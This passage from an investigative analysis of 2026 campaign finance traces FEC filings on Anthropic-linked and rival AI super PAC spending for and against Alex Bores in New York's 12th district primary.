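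The next round of money moved faster. Between June 8 and June 11, five people, four of them Anthropic employees, gave Public First about $2.4 million. On June 12, 11 days before the primary, Public First transferred $2 million to Jobs and Democracy PAC.

Nobody outside the network could see this until Public First filed its report on the night of July 15, 22 days after the vote. When Lasher raised the Anthropic-linked spending at the June 4 debate, neither he nor the voters watching could have looked up that Amodei, the company's chief executive, had already put $1 million into the network. Washington Examiner's *Anthropic CEO donated $1 million to AI regulation super PAC* (2026) was one of the first articles to report the donation.

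Amodei gave the money personally, and legally the gift is his own, though many voters would see little difference between a company and the person who runs it. On the other side, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, gave to Leading the Future in what he calls a personal capacity. Anyone who calls Leading the Future OpenAI's super PAC because of Brockman's donations should probably be willing to call Public First Anthropic's because of Amodei's.

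The filings show that people at Anthropic gave most of the money from named donors, but some donors worked elsewhere. Kate Woolverton, a software engineer at Google DeepMind, gave Public First $250,000 on June 10, and Dillon Bowen of OpenAI gave $5,000 on June 13. Girish Sastry, an independent researcher, gave $75,000 directly to Jobs and Democracy PAC, and Todor Markov of Meta's AI laboratory gave it $50,000. These donations partly confirm what Brad Carson told CNBC about employees of rival companies supporting his group.

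### The most that Anthropic employees could have paid for

Jobs and Democracy PAC mixes its donations in one account, so nobody can say which dollar bought which ad. The filings do set limits.

Public First sent Jobs and Democracy PAC $3.3 million between April and June. Besides Anthropic employees' gifts, Public First had only the $445,842 it started with and $250,000 from Woolverton. Even if it passed along all of that, at least $2.6 million of the transfers came from Anthropic employees. They could have supplied at most $3.15 million, the total they gave before the last transfer on June 12. That total excludes Jermyn's $5,000, which arrived ten days later. Including Leike's direct gift, the maximum is $3.25 million.

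If all of the Anthropic employees' money went to ads for Bores, it covered about 22% of the PAC's $15.03 million. Citation Needed's *Public First*, a page that tracks the network's finances, counts only $13.2 million spent on Bores, which would make the share about 25%. With the $290,000 that another Anthropic employee gave to Dream NYC, employees' money covered at most about 19% of the $19 million that Rogelberg reports for all the pro-Bores groups together.

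These limits apply only to donors whose names are public. An Anthropic employee, an investor in the company, or someone with no connection to it could also have given any amount to Public First Action without appearing in a filing.

All the other named donors combined could have contributed about $900,000. Jobs and Democracy PAC spent $15.03 million on Bores, so at least $10.9 million of that must have come from Public First Action. That is about 72%, or 69% using Citation Needed's lower count. The nonprofit has not named the donors who gave it this money, which paid for most of the PAC's campaign for Bores.

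Citation Needed describes the network as "funded chiefly" by Anthropic. That is fair for individual donations to the super PACs Jobs and Democracy PAC and Public First, since Anthropic employees gave nearly four-fifths of that money. It is harder to support for the network as a whole. Before Anthropic's second donation, Public First Action said it had raised more than $80 million, including $20 million in ten days, according to Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million*. A person familiar with the matter told Axios that Anthropic had given nothing since its initial $20 million. If both statements are right, the company had supplied about a quarter of the money by then.

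### Anthropic's corporate donations

Anthropic announced its first $20 million donation to Public First Action on February 12 and its second on July 21. The second came four weeks after Bores lost, so only the first could have affected the primary.

According to Anthropic, the first gift couldn't have paid for election ads either. In April, a spokesperson told Transformer that the company had restricted the gift "from being used to influence federal elections". In July, Anthropic (2026) described a broader restriction that covered both gifts and also ruled out state and local races. The public knows about these terms only from Anthropic's own statements. The April statement also gave no date for the restriction, which matters a little because Public First Action had sent millions of dollars to its super PACs in February.

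If Anthropic's account is right, many early reports were wrong. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Pledges $20 Million to Candidates Who Favor AI Safety* (2026), published on the day of the announcement, described the company in its headline as giving to candidates. Transformer acknowledged that its earlier coverage had made the same assumption.

The April correction had little effect on headlines. In June, Fortune ran an Associated Press article by Brown, Izaguirre and Riccardi (2026), *OpenAI's backers spent $7.6 million to destroy a state legislator*, with the claim in its headline that Anthropic had spent $10 million to rescue Bores. The text more carefully attributed the spending to political groups "partly funded by Anthropic". Rogelberg, writing after the primary, also began by treating the whole $27 million spent by both sides as the two companies' money.

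The difference between the company and the groups matters legally because federal law bars government contractors from contributing to any federal candidate, party or political committee, though their employees may still contribute. Anthropic received a Defense Department contract worth up to $200 million in July 2025. Before the first donation, the Washington Examiner's *New dark money network could exploit campaign finance loophole* warned that a contractor could get around the ban by giving through a nonprofit.

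Craig Holman, a campaign finance lobbyist at the advocacy group Public Citizen, told the Examiner that it would still be illegal to earmark money for a super PAC and send it through a nonprofit, but that the FEC tended to "look the other way". Penalties can also be small. The Hamilton Company, a contractor, paid a $56,000 fine for giving $300,000 directly to a super PAC in the 2020 elections. Neither Carson nor a Public First spokesperson would rule out taking Anthropic's money when the Examiner asked. Carson said that he had talked to donors inside and outside the industry, and that his project's agenda had drawn the attention of a "diverse coalition".

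A ban on election spending would keep Anthropic's gift well clear of the contractor rule, and the company disclosed the ban only after a reporter asked about that rule. The rule may have been a reason for the ban, though Anthropic's statements don't give it as one. The company said the donations were for the nonprofit's public education and policy work, which is also a good reason to restrict them, and it may have had both reasons.

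### Whether the restricted gift freed other money

A restriction on a gift controls what happens to that gift. It doesn't control what the recipient does with the rest of its budget. Critics of Anthropic can therefore accept that the company's money never reached a super PAC and still argue that it helped Bores, because money is interchangeable. The argument depends on four claims:

- Public First Action had other money that it was free to spend on elections.
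- Without Anthropic's gift, it would have used some of that other money for public education.
- Anthropic's gift paid for that education work instead.
- The nonprofit then put the money it had saved into super PACs, and some of it went to Bores.

The first claim is almost certainly true. Carson told Brown and colleagues that his side had raised $30 million from nongovernmental organizations before Anthropic gave anything. That fits with a figure of nearly $50 million that he gave to the New York Times in February, if the later figure includes Anthropic's $20 million. (If the money did come mainly from other organizations, a list of the nonprofit's donors might just lead to more groups that don't name their own.)

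The second claim matters most. Suppose the nonprofit had $30 million of its own and planned to spend $12 million on education and $18 million on elections. If Anthropic then gave it $20 million for education only, the nonprofit could use that gift for all its education spending and move its own $12 million to elections. The gift would then have increased election spending by $12 million, to $30 million, even though none of the restricted money went to a super PAC.

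Now suppose the nonprofit had planned to spend only $2 million on education. The same gift could free at most $2 million for elections, and the other $18 million would pay for additional education work. If it had planned no education spending, the gift would free nothing. The gift can never add more to election spending than the nonprofit would have spent on education without it. It could add nothing even with a large education budget, if the nonprofit chose to do more education and left its election budget alone.

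Public First Action could have paid for its election work with Carson's $30 million and without Anthropic, as the company's defenders would point out. But that $30 million was also a large pool of unrestricted money that Anthropic's gift could have freed for elections. The nonprofit describes its mission as educating Americans about AI, so it would presumably have spent something on education without the gift. It therefore seems likely that the gift freed some money, but estimating how much would require the nonprofit's budget from before February. In April, Transformer asked what portion of its contributions could go toward elections, and a spokesperson didn't say.

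Citation Needed's list of transfers shows that Public First Action gave its super PACs $50,000 in December 2025 and then $5.5 million between February 17 and 24, within two weeks of Anthropic's announcement. The timing is consistent with Anthropic's gift having released other money, but the March 3 House primaries in Texas and North Carolina could also explain it. The network was spending heavily on those primaries, and a group with money to spend on them would have had to send it in February with or without Anthropic's gift.

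Tax law offers a second way for a restricted gift to help with elections. As Transformer explained, the usual reading of the rules requires a 501(c)(4) to keep political activity below half of its spending. A nonprofit with $30 million could put just under $15 million into elections. If it received another $20 million that it had to spend on education, its total budget would be $50 million and the limit would rise to just under $25 million, even though none of the new money could be spent on elections.

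This probably wasn't decisive here, if the nonprofit's own fundraising totals are right. About $60 million of the $80 million it reported came from donors other than Anthropic. If it had spent all of that $60 million, it could have put nearly $30 million into elections without Anthropic's education money. It gave the three super PACs about $24.3 million through September. The limit might have been tighter earlier in the year, when the nonprofit had raised less.

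Anthropic's gift may well have increased election spending somewhat, and some of the increase could have gone to supporting Bores. That is a much weaker claim than saying Anthropic bought the ads. It would also apply to any large restricted gift to a nonprofit that does political work, even one from a donor who had never heard of Bores.

### The undisclosed donors

After the first-quarter filings came out in April, Transformer's *AI safety PACs should be more transparent about who's funding them* criticized Public First Action for sending at least $5.5 million to super PACs without naming the donors, which it found ironic for a group that lists "Accountability and Transparency" as its top AI policy issue. Since Anthropic's money couldn't go toward elections, all of that money must have come from other donors. At that point, Public First Action was the only AI-related nonprofit of its kind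 funding super PACs. By the end of September, the amount it had sent them had more than quadrupled.

Leading the Future, which Public First Action often accuses of hiding its aims, was more open about its donors. It names the donors to its super PAC, so the public can see who paid for the ads against Bores. It also funds Build American AI, a nonprofit that doesn't disclose its donors, but doesn't use that group as its main way of influencing elections. Transformer also criticized Leading the Future, partly because the AI company Perplexity, a government contractor, had given it $100,000 through a technically separate entity.

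Public First Action declined to comment on its donors as a general policy. A spokesperson, Anthony Rivera-Rodriguez, didn't address the complaint but said the group was working to raise the public's call for safeguards in an election that "anti-regulatory voices are trying to buy". Michael Cohen, then the largest named individual donor, responded to the complaint by saying that using a nonprofit to keep some contributions private "seems pretty standard". When Transformer asked why he had given to the super PAC, where his name would be public, he said he wanted to counteract the AI industry's political spending.

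The article acknowledged that funding a super PAC through such a nonprofit is "not uncommon in Washington". Cohen's answer is therefore a defense against the charge that Public First Action did something unusual or illegal. It is a weaker defense for a group that wants to hold AI companies to a higher standard than the one they consider normal.

Transformer conceded that the two kinds of transparency have different purposes. Rules for AI companies are meant to help outsiders judge whether a model is dangerous, while campaign disclosure is meant to prevent corruption and tell voters who is trying to influence them. Someone could consistently want the first without caring much about the second. Still, Public First Action's secrecy hurt its side of the argument in New York, where Leading the Future kept saying that Anthropic and its "dark-money groups" were paying for Bores. The best reply would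 have been a list of donors with few links to Anthropic, but Public First Action either had no such list or preferred not to publish it.

The secrecy also increased concern about conflicts of interest. Voters who know that a teachers' union or an AI executive helped elect someone can watch how that person votes on schools or AI, but they can't do this when about $11 million comes from donors they can't identify. Bores may not have known who the donors were either, which would reduce the risk of a favor in return, although a donor can always tell a candidate privately.

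In July the FEC questioned whether Jobs and Democracy PAC had filed some of its 48-hour reports on time in the period before June 3. The PAC acknowledged the concern in its August letter and said it had put new procedures in place for its staff and vendors.

### Dream NYC, Chris Larsen and Guardrails Alliance

Dream NYC was much smaller than the Public First network and, at least early on, depended more on one person. It raised $402,510 through March 31, of which Daniel Ziegler, an Anthropic employee, gave $290,000 (72%). Dylan Mavrides, who works at the trading firm Jane Street, gave $100,000, and Elizabeth Wirsching gave $12,500, according to Transformer's tracker. By early June, Dream NYC had reported spending $581,549 for Bores, so it must have raised at least about $179,000 more after March, unless it still owed some of that money.

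Dream NYC is the closest of the pro-Bores groups to a super PAC funded by Anthropic money, but that money came from an employee rather than the company. The group's total was also very small for this race. If Anthropic employees had supplied every dollar it had spent by early June, their maximum share of the Anthropic-linked groups' spending would rise by only about two percentage points.

Larsen, the co-founder and executive chairman of the cryptocurrency company Ripple, gave You Can Push Back $3 million on April 10 and $500,000 on April 21, according to Follow the Crypto's *Chris Larsen*. He regularly donates to Democrats but usually gives far less. His next-largest gifts on Follow the Crypto's list, which goes back to 2023, are $1 million each to a super PAC that supports House Democrats and to Jane Fonda's climate PAC.

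Larsen's investment in Anthropic gives him a financial interest in its success, which is a reason to mention the investment when discussing his spending, as most reports did. But the investment doesn't make his $3.5 million Anthropic's money. Larsen said hespent it because he disliked seeing OpenAI's president and his allies threaten a candidate, and an investor with that motive would have acted the same way.

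Guardrails Alliance is the clearest example of money from outside the technology industry supporting Bores. Besides the teachers' and professors' unions and the Working Families Party, its funders include the Movement Voter Project, the women's rights group UltraViolet Action, and individual donors such as current and former tech workers, according to Wimbish in The American Prospect. Its first ad buy cost $250,000, so it was one of the smallest spenders.

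The people behind it were not eager to be associated with Anthropic. Adam Green, a founding board member of the group's sister nonprofit, told Wimbish that Anthropic had more money but "doesn't have clean hands" to attack other AI companies over jobs and children. He thought a group without AI money, unlike an Anthropic-funded one, could turn Leading the Future's spending into a liability. Green supported the same candidate as the Anthropic-linked groups, so he had no obvious reason to exaggerate their weakness, although he did have a new organization to promote.

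### Gifts to Bores's own campaign

Anthropic employees also gave directly to Bores's campaign, separately from the super PACs and subject to the normal contribution limits. By early June, Transformer's tracker listed 56 of these contributions, worth $186,000. They averaged about $3,300 each, close to the $3,500 maximum for the primary.

Employees of other AI developers also gave to him. The tracker lists $73,800 from people at Google, $57,500 from people at OpenAI, $23,000 from people at Microsoft and $16,250 from people at Meta. Anthropic's staff gave slightly more than half of the combined total, even though the company is much smaller than Google, Microsoft or Meta. The 21 contributions from OpenAI employees are perhaps more surprising, since OpenAI's president was helping pay for the ads against Bores.

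These totals are the best available support for Josh Vlasto's claim that people connected to Anthropic were behind Bores's campaign. But Vlasto was talking about the start of the campaign, and the totals don't show how much of the money came in then. They also show that Bores was unusually popular with people who build AI for a living, including many whose employers would have had to comply with his law.

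## What the super PACs bought

Most of the super PAC money for Bores paid for digital and television advertising. Jobs and Democracy PAC, the largest spender, bought nearly all of its ads through one consulting firm. Dream NYC had a smaller budget and spent a larger share of it on mail. Guardrails Alliance paid for two videos in the last week of the campaign. Politico linked You Can Push Back to a group of new TikTok and Instagram accounts. Neither Jobs and Democracy PAC nor Dream NYC reported spending anything against Lasher or the other candidates.

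### One filing, line by line

On June 10, Jobs and Democracy PAC's treasurer, Jorge Badillo, sent the FEC a *24/48 Hour Report of Independent Expenditures* (2026). It lists three payments in support of Bores, all to Bryson Gillette of Santa Barbara, California.

| Purpose | Amount | PAC's running total for the race |
|---|---|---|
| Digital buy | $209,268.79 | $3,691,938.50 |
| Television buy | $212,520.26 | $3,904,458.76 |
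| Digital ad production | $36,000.00 | $3,940,458.76 |

The payments total $457,789.05. The PAC committed to them on June 5 and the ads reached the public on June 9, so Badillo had 24 hours to report them.

A "buy" pays for airtime or online space, and "production" pays for making the ad. Placing these ads cost almost 12 times as much as making them. Anyone can check the running total against earlier filings. For example, subtracting the first payment from the first total shows that the PAC had already reported about $3.48 million in the race.

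The form has no fields for which stations or websites carried the ads, what the ads were called or how many people saw them. It also doesn't separate Bryson Gillette's fee from what the firm paid the stations and websites. The television figure is therefore what the PAC paid its consultant, and the airtime may have cost less.

Bryson Gillette worked for the network generally, not just on the Bores race. The firm received all but about $9,000 of the payments, across all races, that Jobs and Democracy PAC had reported in its quick filings by June 12. In April, for instance, the PAC paid it $75,720 for an ad and online space to support Brian Poindexter, a House candidate in Ohio.

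Relying on one vendor isn't improper, but it limits what the public can learn. In May, the Campaign Legal Center made a more serious allegation against the other side, accusing Think Big and its Republican counterpart, American Mission, of hiding which companies made their ads, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Super PACs Are Improperly Hiding Payments, FEC Complaint Says* (2026). Each super PAC allegedly sent more than 90% of its spending to two Delaware corporations that registered on the same day and listed mail centers as their addresses.

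### Television, digital and mail

The PAC's filings for April 28 to June 12 list 24 payments supporting Bores, totaling $4.33 million. Grouping them by purpose gives an estimate of how the PAC divided its spending among types of media.

| Purpose | April 28–May 29 | June 5–12 | Total | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digital | $649,452 | $1,456,631 | $2,106,083 | 49% |
| Television | $758,734 | $825,907 | $1,584,641 | 37% |
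| Mail | $553,359 | $0 | $553,359 | 13% |
| Production | $18,000 | $72,000 | $90,000 | 2% |

This sample covers 29% of the $15.03 million that the PAC eventually spent on Bores, according to Transformer's tracker. It leaves out about $1.5 million from before April 28 and about $9 million from the end of the race.

The result also depends heavily on one digital purchase of $948,528, dated June 10. Without it, television would make up 47% of the sample and digital 34%. Digital advertising probably got nearly three-fifths of the money if the last $9 million followed the June pattern, but television may have got about half if that large purchase was a one-off. Digital and television together clearly got most of the money, but it's hard to say which got more.

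The refund that Jobs and Democracy PAC described in its August letter adds only a little more doubt. It was for a digital purchase made by June 3 and disclosed in a 24-hour report. Reports on the New York race were still on the 48-hour schedule then, so the refund probably concerned another candidate. Even if it involved Bores, the largest digital purchase for him in that part of the sample was only $158,755.

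In May the PAC spread its money evenly, paying $154,295 for television, $158,755 for digital ads and $153,468 for mail on May 29. The June payments include no mail, which makes sense because printing and delivery take time, while a campaign can add online ads almost immediately. Online ads are also easier than broadcast television to aim at one House district, since New York's stations reach millions of people outside the 12th.

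Each production charge was either $18,000 or $36,000, and the Ohio ad also cost $18,000 to produce. If Bryson Gillette charged a flat $18,000 per ad, these payments covered five new ads for Bores between mid-May and June 10. The flat fee is a guess, and the firm might have counted several short versions as one ad.

The network's first purchase for Bores is not in the sample. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic-Backed Group Jumps Into New York Congressional Race* (2026) reported on February 19 that the network was spending $450,000. Dream NYC had started about a week earlier. Bores's own campaign told The Verge (2026) that it placed its first ad buy on May 11, nearly seven months after he entered the race.

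For almost three months, super PACs paid for ads introducing Bores to Manhattan while his own campaign bought none. During that time, people he could not legally direct were choosing how to present him. The timing isn't evidence of coordination, because a campaign that sees someone else's ads on television can save its money for later without speaking to the people who bought them.

### Dream NYC's mail

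Dream NYC spent less and bought from different firms. Its pre-primary report lists $800,669 in independent expenditures from April 1 to June 3. It spent $508,480 of that (64%) on nine mailings.

Prestige WW, a firm in McLean, Virginia, handled all nine mailings. The first reached voters on April 15 and the ninth on June 3, an average of more than one a week. Five of the nine cost exactly $55,034.08, and a sixth cost nine cents less. Dream NYC probably sent the same number of pieces each time, perhaps to much the same list of voters.

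The rest of the money in that report went to:

- $187,500 for digital ads and $62,500 for television, through Lim Consulting Services
- $32,199 for digital production, by Jacobson & Zilber Strategies
- $9,990 for a newspaper ad, through Statewide Impact Media

Dream NYC bought more television and digital advertising after June 3, but it kept mailing. Its *24/48 Hour Report of Independent Expenditures* (2026), filed on June 11, lists a single item, another $55,034.08 mailing from Prestige. From February to June 11, Dream NYC spent about $1.84 million on Bores, with 40% going to mail, 30% to digital ads and 24% to television. It also spent $1,332 on text messages in February.

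Mail suits a low-turnout primary because a sender can use the voter file to reach only registered Democrats. But Jobs and Democracy PAC was also mailing the district, and both groups ordered mailers on May 8, May 15 and May 19. A Democrat on both lists could have received several pro-Bores leaflets within a few days from groups most people had never heard of.

The pre-primary report also shows that Daniel Ziegler, an Anthropic employee and Dream NYC's largest early donor, gave the group another $500,000 in May. This brought his total to $790,000, about two-thirds of what the group had raised by June 3. An OpenAI employee, Juan Felipe Ceron Uribe, gave $200,000. Counting Ziegler's new gift, Anthropic employees could have paid for at most about 21% of all the pro-Bores groups' spending, instead of 19%.

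Dream NYC spent another $124,245 on running costs. The largest payment was $75,000 to Prestige for digital consulting, on top of the mail contract. Dream NYC also paid $28,500 to two research consultants and $15,000 to Arete Public Affairs, a communications firm in Brooklyn.

### What the ads told voters

In one ad, the Public First network told viewers that Bores, "as a computer engineer", had seen "how dangerous unregulated AI could be" and had written the RAISE Act to "hold big tech accountable", according to News Times' *'I got crushed'* (mid-June 2026).

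The passage is entirely about AI. It doesn't mention Trump, immigration enforcement or billionaires, although all three were obvious subjects for a Manhattan Democratic primary and Bores could have talked about leaving Palantir over its work for ICE. It doesn't mention Leading the Future or Anthropic either.

Federal law requires a super PAC to name itself in its television ads, but not its donors. The name "Jobs and Democracy PAC" could plausibly belong to a group of trade unionists. A viewer who heard the PAC promise to hold big tech companies accountable would have had no reason to suspect that some of its money came from employees of an AI company.

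Both networks had "largely shied away" from mentioning AI in their ads elsewhere, according to News Times. In Utah, for example, a super PAC in the Public First network spent more than $950,000 to support Celeste Maloy, a Republican member of Congress. An ad for her quoted Trump saying that she "will never let you down", though the group said it supported her partly because she had "worked the issue" of AI regulation.

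Leading the Future's side seems to have done the same. An ad for Val Hoyle, a Democratic congresswoman from Oregon, praised her for "standing up to big pharma, fighting for local jobs". News Times doesn't name the sponsor, but the ad was almost certainly Leading the Future's, because Transformer lists no spending on Hoyle by Jobs and Democracy PAC, the Public First network's Democratic super PAC.

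An interest group usually advertises whatever is most popular about the candidate it supports, and most voters don't choose a candidate because of AI policy. This makes it harder to treat the networks' wins and losses as evidence of what voters think about AI regulation, since a voter who liked Hoyle's record on drug prices wasn't expressing a view on state AI laws.

Manhattan was different partly because Leading the Future had already attacked the RAISE Act there. The network probably advertised the law because it thought doing so would win votes. Praising Bores for his AI law also fit Public First Action's stated purpose of protecting legislators who work on AI, but ads about rent could have served that purpose too, since other politicians would still have learned of the spending from news coverage.

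Bores's campaign hadn't planned to put AI safety at the center of the race, according to Nguyen's *Why corporate AI super PACs spent $27 million on a local election* (2026). In her view, the feuding super PACs "pushed that label onto him". This is a drawback of independent spending for the candidate it helps. Jobs and Democracy PAC could spend $15 million describing Bores as the AI candidate, and his staff could not legally ask it to talk about housing instead. By June, though, Bores was writing essays about the AI money being spent against him, so he had accepted the label to some extent.

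### Guardrails Alliance's two videos

Guardrails Alliance, funded by unions and progressive organizations, registered in May and spent $250,000 on two videos on June 18, five days before the vote. In one, the group accused "AI oligarchs and one of Trump's biggest donors" of trying to buy the seat with millions of dollars, according to *Tech Industry Defector in NY-12 Gets Boost From New Super PAC* (Wimbish, 2026).

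The quoted passage is about who was attacking Bores and doesn't mention the RAISE Act. The "AI oligarchs" and the Trump donor are evidently Leading the Future's backers, although the lines Wimbish quotes don't name the super PAC. The video's call to "send them a message" was close to Bores's own argument about the race.

Guardrails Alliance could make this attack more easily than the Public First network. If Jobs and Democracy PAC had complained about AI money buying the seat, opponents could have pointed to its own rich donors. The network would also have been in an awkward position if it had denounced a Trump donor in Manhattan while an ad for its Utah candidate relied on Trump's praise. The groups' donors may therefore have affected what each could comfortably say, although nobody involved has said so.

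Shaunna Thomas, a co-founder of Guardrails Alliance, told the New York Times that the group wasn't trying to match Leading the Future "dollar for dollar", Nguyen reported. The group's purchase was less than 2% of what Jobs and Democracy PAC spent on Bores. The group had already raised $5 million, according to Wimbish, so it could have afforded a much larger campaign if it had started earlier or cared more about this race.

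### The TikTok and Instagram accounts

Chris Larsen's super PAC, You Can Push Back, spent $3.3 million supporting Bores, according to WYSU's *AI and tech are trying to influence the midterm elections* (2026). The group reported the first $1.90 million in a single filing, according to Transformer's tracker.

The super PAC may also have promoted Bores less visibly, through new social media accounts. A few weeks before the primary, Jack Schlossberg suggested on X that bots and fake accounts were working against him on Bores's behalf. Politico investigated and verified at least eight new TikTok and Instagram accounts posting pro-Bores content. According to Nguyen, it found enough evidence to suggest a connection to You Can Push Back, which declined to comment.

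Politico's findings support part of what Schlossberg said. It concluded that the accounts belonged to a coordinated effort, but its evidence linked them to Larsen's super PAC, not to Bores or his staff. If the campaign had asked for the posts, that could have been illegal coordination, but the link to the super PAC doesn't show that it did. New accounts also aren't necessarily bots, since somebody may have been paying real people to make videos.

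People tend to discount a political ad because they know someone paid for it. Short videos from what look like ordinary New Yorkers can seem like real enthusiasm, especially to the younger voters Schlossberg was courting. You Can Push Back misled people in a way that a television ad naming its sponsor does not, if it paid for the accounts without making that clear.

The eight new accounts probably reached few people compared with the millions of dollars of advertising, unless some of the videos became very popular. The episode may have hurt Bores more by supporting his opponents' complaint that technology money was behind his campaign. To report it, Politico had to ask Dream NYC and Jobs and Democracy PAC whether they were responsible too. Nguyen thought this showed how many technology-funded groups were now working for Bores.

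### The coordination concern about Dream NYC

In its April article on the donors behind AI super PACs, Transformer reported that Dream NYC's close ties to Bores's campaign had led a government accountability group to raise concerns about "potentially illegal coordination". The article didn't describe the ties, identify the group, or mention a formal complaint or ruling.

Dream NYC had spent less than $250,000 on Bores at that point, so the concern came before most of its advertising. The concern could still apply to the later spending if the ties continued.

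The FEC's coordination test has three parts, and only the conduct part, which concerns what Dream NYC and the campaign did together, would be in dispute.

Close ties between a candidate and a super PAC don't prove that they coordinated. If a friend of Bores ran the super PAC and had dinner with him every week, it would look bad and they would have plenty of opportunities to coordinate. But an investigator would still need evidence that they dealt with each other over the ads, such as emails, messages or testimony.

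Shared consultants are another possible route. An investigator could check whether Bores's campaign paid Prestige, Lim, Arete or any other firm in Dream NYC's reports. A match would be worth pursuing but wouldn't be proof by itself.

Small political firms often have several clients in the same race. On June 8, Lim Consulting Services was also working on $1.75 million of ads about Lasher for an unrelated super PAC, according to Nuestro PAC's *24/48 Hour Report of Independent Expenditures* (2026). The firm was therefore buying advertising for two outside groups in the same House primary.

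Bores's campaign avoided discussing the super PACs linked to Anthropic, according to Nguyen. That silence is hard to interpret because a careful lawyer would probably recommend it whether or not the campaign had done anything wrong. Badillo certified in Dream NYC's filings that its spending was independent, but every committee that files these reports must do so.

The public evidence is therefore weak. An unnamed watchdog's concern about unspecified ties is a reason to ask questions, but treating it as a finding would be unfair to Bores. The lack of a ruling does not prove that nothing happened, especially if Craig Holman is right that the FEC tends to ignore possible violations.

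### One treasurer for two super PACs

Badillo signed the filings of both Dream NYC and Jobs and Democracy PAC. The two committees also gave the same address and box number in an office building on F Street in Washington. Their FEC registration numbers are only 305 apart, which suggests they registered around the same time.

A treasurer files a committee's reports and is responsible for their accuracy, but may have no say in its strategy. Small committees often hire an outside specialist for this work. Badillo seems to be one, since ProPublica's *Victory Pac* lists him as the treasurer of another super PAC in the 2024 elections. If so, the shared address is where the paperwork goes, and not necessarily where anyone plans advertising.

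The overlap is still a reason to doubt that Dream NYC and the Public First network were entirely unconnected. Someone at one group may have recommended Badillo to the other, or the same people may have helped set up both. Their purchases look more separate, since Jobs and Democracy PAC bought its ads through Bryson Gillette, which doesn't appear in Dream NYC's pre-primary report. Ordering mail on the same days could reflect a shared plan, but it could equally mean that neither group knew what the other was sending.

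Super PACs may legally plan together as long as they stay independent of the candidate, so the fact that the two groups shared a treasurer, Badillo, isn't evidence that either coordinated with Bores. It would matter only if Badillo had also worked for the campaign or passed along information from it, and his signature on both groups' filings doesn't show that he did.

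## How the spending compared with Leading the Future's

By election day, the groups supporting Bores had outspent Leading the Future by roughly two to one. The exact ratio depends on which groups count as his supporters and which total for Jobs and Democracy PAC is right. But Think Big, the Leading the Future affiliate that paid for the attack ads against him, started spending two months before any super PAC spent on his behalf, and until the last week it had spent more than Jobs and Democracy PAC.

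### The published totals

Nearly all published figures for this race are tallies of the same FEC filings. *The AI Industry's Bid to Buy the 2026 Elections*, an online log, updated both networks' totals every few days until June 22. Transformer and Citation Needed have kept their trackers going longer. Transformer's *Think Big* and Citation Needed's *Leading the Future* cover the spending against Bores.

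| Source | Date in 2026 | What it counts | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newsday | June 17 | Jobs and Democracy PAC, for Bores | Over $6 million |
| Newsday | June 17 | Groups partly funded by Anthropic, for Bores | Over $10 million |
| *The AI Industry's Bid to Buy the 2026 Elections* | June 22 | Jobs and Democracy PAC, for Bores | $10.8 million |
| FEC filings | June 23 | Jobs and Democracy PAC, for Bores | $13.1 million |
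| Citation Needed | After the primary | Jobs and Democracy PAC, for Bores | $13.2 million |
| Transformer | December 1 | Jobs and Democracy PAC, for Bores | $15.03 million |
| Rogelberg | June 26 | All "pro-safety" super PACs, for Bores | $19 million |
| Transformer's count, as given by The Verge | June | All pro-Bores groups | $19.4 million |
| Leading the Future, in The New Republic | Days before the vote | Five super PACs, for Bores | $21 million |
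| Newsday | June 17 | Think Big, against Bores | $7.6 million |
| Transformer | December 1 | Think Big, against Bores | $8.16 million |

The log listed Think Big's spending at $8.15 million four days before the vote, and Transformer's December total is almost the same. The sources differ mainly on how much was spent to support Bores.

Timing explains some of that. Jobs and Democracy PAC was spending so fast in June that any total went out of date within days. In the log, its spending on Bores rose from $6.85 million on June 17 to $10.8 million on June 22. Newsday's "more than $6 million" was accurate when it appeared but was less than half of what the PAC eventually spent.

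The totals also depend on which groups are counted. The $19 million and $19.4 million figures include Chris Larsen's super PAC, You Can Push Back, which isn't one of the Anthropic-linked groups. Newsday's figure of more than $10 million is harder to reproduce, because Jobs and Democracy PAC and Dream NYC had together spent about $8.7 million by then. The article describes Larsen's $3.5 million as additional money, but the $10 million may already have included some of it.

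### Two totals for the same PAC

Jobs and Democracy PAC's total is either about $13.2 million or about $15 million, and late filings don't fully explain the difference. Sledge (2026), in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, put the two networks' combined spending on Bores at $21.3 million. Subtracting Think Big's $8.15 million leaves about $13.15 million for Jobs and Democracy PAC. That analysis came out on October 29, long after the PAC's report on its June spending was due.

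The trackers' figures for other spending are close. Transformer puts Think Big's national spending at $18.79 million and Citation Needed puts it at $18.7 million, so the discrepancy probably comes from Jobs and Democracy PAC's own filings on Bores.

Transformer's *About This Tracker* says the tracker uses both the committees' 24-hour reports and their regular reports. An ad normally appears in both, so anyone combining them has to match the two entries to avoid counting it twice. Anyone using only the 24-hour reports will miss spending that a committee first disclosed later. Transformer's system automatically replaces a filing when the committee amends it, which prevents double counting from amendments but not necessarily from ads that appear in both types of report.

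Amendments can involve a lot of money. In early March, according to the log, Jobs and Democracy PAC withdrew about $1 million of reported spending against Jesse Jackson Jr., a House candidate in Illinois, by changing every item to zero. (The canceled purchase probably also explains the apparent $979,408 refund from Bryson Gillette.)

The PAC's bank balance provides a rough check on how much it spent on Bores. It paid out $20.07 million through September, but about $1 million came back from Bryson Gillette and about $2.9 million went to supporting other Democrats, leaving roughly $16.2 million. If the PAC spent $15.03 million on Bores, it had about $1.2 million for everything else, which seems reasonable. If it spent $13.2 million, it had $3 million left, which would be a lot for a committee that left its advertising to one firm.

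This favors the higher total but doesn't confirm it, because the PAC could have transferred some of the money to other committees. Transformer's *An AI safety group hid its election spending through a Latino-focused PAC* describes $2 million from Public First reaching a Colorado race that way. A similar transfer by Jobs and Democracy PAC would make the lower total plausible again.

### Leading the Future's $21 million

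Leading the Future told The New Republic that Anthropic and its allies had spent "$21 million across 5 dark-money super PACs" on Bores. At the time, filings showed about $16 million, even counting the groups with no known Anthropic money. Leading the Future may have included advertising that the groups had booked but not yet reported. It didn't name the five super PACs or explain how it reached the total.

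The number was close. The total is $20.4 million, combining Transformer's December figure for Jobs and Democracy PAC with $3.3 million from You Can Push Back, $1.84 million from Dream NYC and $250,000 from Guardrails Alliance. The description of the spending as dark money from Anthropic's network was less accurate. It doesn't fit Larsen's group, because he gave under his own name, or Guardrails Alliance, which a teachers' union helped fund.

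These are the ratios that each way of counting produces:

| What counts as money for Bores | For | Against | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jobs and Democracy PAC, filings on primary day | $13.1 million | $8.15 million | 1.6 to 1 |
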